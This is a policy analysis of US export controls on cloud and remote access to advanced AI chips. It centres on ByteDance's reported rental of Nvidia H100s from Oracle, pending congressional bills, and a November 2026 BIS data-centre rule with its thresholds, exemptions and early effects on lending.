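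### Do limits reduce use or move it?

Opponents of limits predict that a Chinese company refused by an American cloud provider will go to a foreign one or buy Chinese chips. Renting in the United States stayed legal throughout ByteDance's growth in Southeast Asia, so that growth is not an example of this. ByteDance may have gone abroad to avoid American surveillance, or because DayOne could build quickly there.

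A ban covering only American data centres would probably have moved much of the work abroad. ByteDance already had suppliers in Johor, and foreign clouds offered the same Nvidia chips. This argument is much weaker against a limit that also covers foreign data centres, because a cloud in Malaysia or Norway needs Nvidia's chips too. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres anywhere, as The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) noted. Under that rule, the main legal alternative is Chinese hardware.

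The rule appears to have reduced use in its first weeks. One sign was Moonshot's cancelled deal. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. Nvidia told its partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Reuters reported on 12 November that some companies had contacted data-centre operators abroad about reserving capacity before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Their hurry suggests that Chinese chips are not an easy substitute.

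Lau nevertheless expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. Analysts at Citi and Nomura agreed that the rule would help Chinese chipmakers, whose shares rose the day after BIS announced it, according to *美国收紧海外先进算力访问 如何影响中国AI公司？* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报. Nomura also thought that ByteDance and Alibaba might gain an advantage over smaller Chinese developers, because the two companies already had many GPUs and more money.

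ByteDance had begun this shift before the rule, while it could still rent freely. In May 2026, it was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget to reduce geopolitical risk and in response to Beijing's wishes, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Some of its future spending on Chinese chips would therefore have happened without any limit on rental, although such a limit may have been one of the risks it had in mind. How much work moves to those chips depends on how many of them Chinese factories can make. Alibaba's chip unit, the second-largest Chinese supplier of data-centre AI chips, shipped only 133,000 in the first half of 2026.

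## US measures, and whether they would have stopped the rental

When Gardizy's article appeared, the Commerce Department had already proposed a rule for American cloud providers. The draft of 29 January 2024 would have required them to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the department when a foreign customer trained certain large AI models. The draft was based on two presidential orders, not on the export control statute. Trump had signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the requirement to report model training.

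Cloud providers objected that checking every foreign customer would be expensive and that customers would move to foreign rivals with fewer checks. The comment period closed five weeks before Gardizy's article, so the rule was not in force in June 2024.

The identity check would have achieved little if it had been in force, because Oracle knew who ByteDance was. The government could have learned something new from the training report, but the requirement covered only models that might help with cyberattacks. The draft left the technical definition of these models for later. Biden's order provisionally defined them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so such a cluster would need 100,000 of them, and nobody has suggested that ByteDance rented that many in Virginia. Oracle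 would have had nothing to report under that definition. The draft also let the department restrict particular customers' accounts, but only to deal with malicious cyber activity.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in effect, but BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. In June 2026 members of Congress were still proposing to make cloud companies verify their users, which suggests that no rule already required it.

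### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, addresses the gap that made the Oracle rental legal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill would add remote access to that list and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

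Williams explains in *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud* that the bill defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a controlled item over a network connection, including a cloud service, from outside the place where the hardware is installed. A ByteDance engineer in Beijing who uses an H100 in Virginia fits this definition. The definition applies less clearly if Oracle's customer was an American subsidiary with engineers in California, because the EAR does not generally treat a company organised in the United States as a foreign person.

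The bill authorises controls on remote access to an item after a finding that its use could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). BIS would still have to write a rule before any restriction took effect. If the bill had been law in June 2024, the rental would therefore have stayed legal until BIS decided to act. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) is less exact. It describes the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from remote access without a licence, which makes it sound as if the prohibition would begin at once.

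The House first passed the bill by voice vote on 9 September 2024, three months after the Oracle report, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee the next day, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored a new version, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (*S. 3519*, 2025). PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse again and have to be reintroduced.

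One argument for the bill was that BIS lacked the power to regulate cloud rental. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says that the newer chip controls had exposed what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority, and that this helped the bill pass the House. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief, also calls for the statute to make BIS's authority clear, but says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. BIS has since extended its controls considerably without the bill, by regulating shipments of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Those controls don't cover chips that never leave the United States, so for those chips the argument for new legislation is as strong as it was in 2024.

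### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a bill specifically about American providers. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the problem as adversaries renting a restricted chip "through an American cloud computing provider", which is what ByteDance reportedly did.

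The sponsors describe their bill slightly differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, Gottheimer says it gives companies the "legal clarity" to report misuse, which sounds voluntary, while Moolenaar says it "will require" them to verify who their users are. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* cites the bill's text and supports Moolenaar, saying that providers would have to determine whether specified foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models. The bill most likely makes the identity check compulsory and lets the provider decide whether to report misuse.

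On that reading, the measure would not have stopped the Oracle rental and might not have revealed it. The two small providers that, in Gardizy's account, turned ByteDance down evidently knew who they were dealing with, and so did Oracle. The government would have heard about the deal only if Oracle had chosen to report a lawful contract with a large customer. An identity check is more useful when a Chinese company rents through an intermediary or under an unfamiliar name.

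### How the remote access rule works

BIS released the remote access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. But the idea was older. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was finishing the rule and that it might help answer criticism.

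The rule regulates the supply of chips to the provider. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese, as it did under the older headquarters test. BIS includes indirect access, which should cover a rental through a middleman. It says it will review licence applications case by case.

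According to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), the rule goes further than the EAR's usual test of knowledge by presuming that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it. A supplier therefore gains no legal protection by not asking about ownership.

The provider can also need a licence long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian company buys H100s to serve local banks and a year later rents them to ByteDance. Morrison Foerster says the rule covers this change of use, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. No one can rely on the EAR's *de minimis* exemption, which frees some foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

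"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million across the chips. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie, in its account of the AI Diffusion Rule, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also works out to about 15,800 each. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

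A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of AI training. At the hourly price of $1.33 per chip that Tom's Hardware found, it would cost about $9 million a year to rent. At 40 per cent efficiency, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. ByteDance could use it to adapt existing models and run many experiments below the threshold, but could not train a leading model on it in a useful amount of time.

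A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by Nvidia's specifications, so roughly 330 of them reach the limit. The cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance, with 36,000 B200s, would have more than 100 times the TPP limit. Fewer than five of its 500 racks would be enough to require a licence.

A provider can't avoid the limit just by spreading one customer over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlinked providers would presumably each count only their own chips. ByteDance could then rent 700 H100s from each of several companies without any of them needing a licence, though it would struggle to use the chips together for one large training run. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the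 main subjects of public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

BIS gave existing providers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It threatens only to restrict future exports to them, not to switch off the chips they already have, but a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will soon have trouble competing.

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so Oracle could still receive H100s in Johor without this licence. It would need a licence under the data centre provision if it planned to rent more than about 760 of them to ByteDance. BIS's summary lists no exemption from that provision for American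 companies.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The data centre provision exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance's most famous product is a recommender system, so the exemption could cover a good deal of its work.

The exemption also makes the purpose of a rental decisive, and the purpose of the Oracle rental is unclear. The exemption would protect the same arrangement today, even in Malaysia, if ByteDance used the chips to recommend videos to TikTok users, but not if it used them to train a language model. An H100 can switch between these jobs from one day to the next. Perhaps a provider could tell a recommender from a very large language model by how each uses memory and the network, but ByteDance would have a strong incentive to describe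 a mixed cluster as a recommender. The exemption will be hard to police unless BIS specifies in its licences or guidance what evidence a provider should collect.

### Whether the rule reaches data centres in the United States

BIS's mixed wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers chips inside the United States, and none of the published commentary explicitly addresses how it treats a data centre in Virginia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule's target as third-country data centres, and Johnson (2026) refers to third-party data centres abroad in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

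The rule probably does not cover the Oracle rental, though this is an inference from how the provision works. The provision covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only when there is an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and the rental involved none of these. The change-of-use provision does not cover the rental either, because it requires an in-country transfer, which has to take place abroad. On this reading, "wherever located" still has a purpose, because it puts Norway under the same rule as Malaysia.

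Two parts of the rule might still affect Oracle in the United States. If its sites in Virginia and Johor counted as linked, BIS could include the Virginia chips in the total when Oracle sent new ones to Johor. The 90-day provision applies to "any data center", so, read literally, it would require Oracle to get a licence for Virginia, although it is unclear what act the licence would permit. Because Oracle needs to send chips to its foreign data centres, it might give up a customer over even a doubtful threat of export restrictions, or it might ask BIS first.

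If the inference is right, the rule treats the same rental more strictly in Malaysia than in the United States. A company in ByteDance's position that lost its Malaysian chips could try to rent replacements from Oracle in the United States without needing a licence. Supporters of supervised rental might welcome that move, because American officials could monitor the work more easily. But the rule would still allow the arrangement that Gardizy reported.

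### Early effects abroad

Lenders reacted before BIS had to make a decision. According to Faisal's summary, Bloomberg reported on 18 November that a $480 million loan for Aolani had frozen and that five lenders were discussing whether to pull out. A week later, Bloomberg reported that several banks were reassessing the loan. The loan is about a fifth of the reported cost of Aolani's cluster for ByteDance, but it is unclear whether it was for that project.

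Bloomberg counted four affected loans, worth $7.8 billion in total. The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian buildings serve ByteDance and other customers. Citigroup and JPMorgan reportedly added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let lenders declare a default. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for GPUs in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings thought lenders would stay cautious even if the government reversed the rule.

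The freeze is good evidence that the rule makes new clusters harder to finance. It does little to show whether ByteDance has lost any of the chips it already rents, because loans mostly pay for future capacity and nobody had reported a cancelled loan by the end of November. Existing providers also have until February to obtain licences.

### What changed when BIS began to license sales

In June 2024, a limit on renting H100s would have supported a near-total ban on selling them to China. BIS loosened that ban in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, including the H100. ByteDance may now be able to buy H100s instead of renting them.

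The Federal Register sets out the licdeences' conditions. A seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and its sales must not divert production capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must therefore screen remote users, a duty Oracle did not have when it rented H100s to ByteDance.

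BIS now reviews a sale of chips of that class to Beijing and a large rental of them in Malaysia in a similar way. The rental limit does more to protect the lead in newer chips such as the B200, which BIS still bars from sale to China. But BIS promises to consider on its merits any application to rent B200s to a Chinese company, so how strict the limit is will depend on what it does with the first applications.
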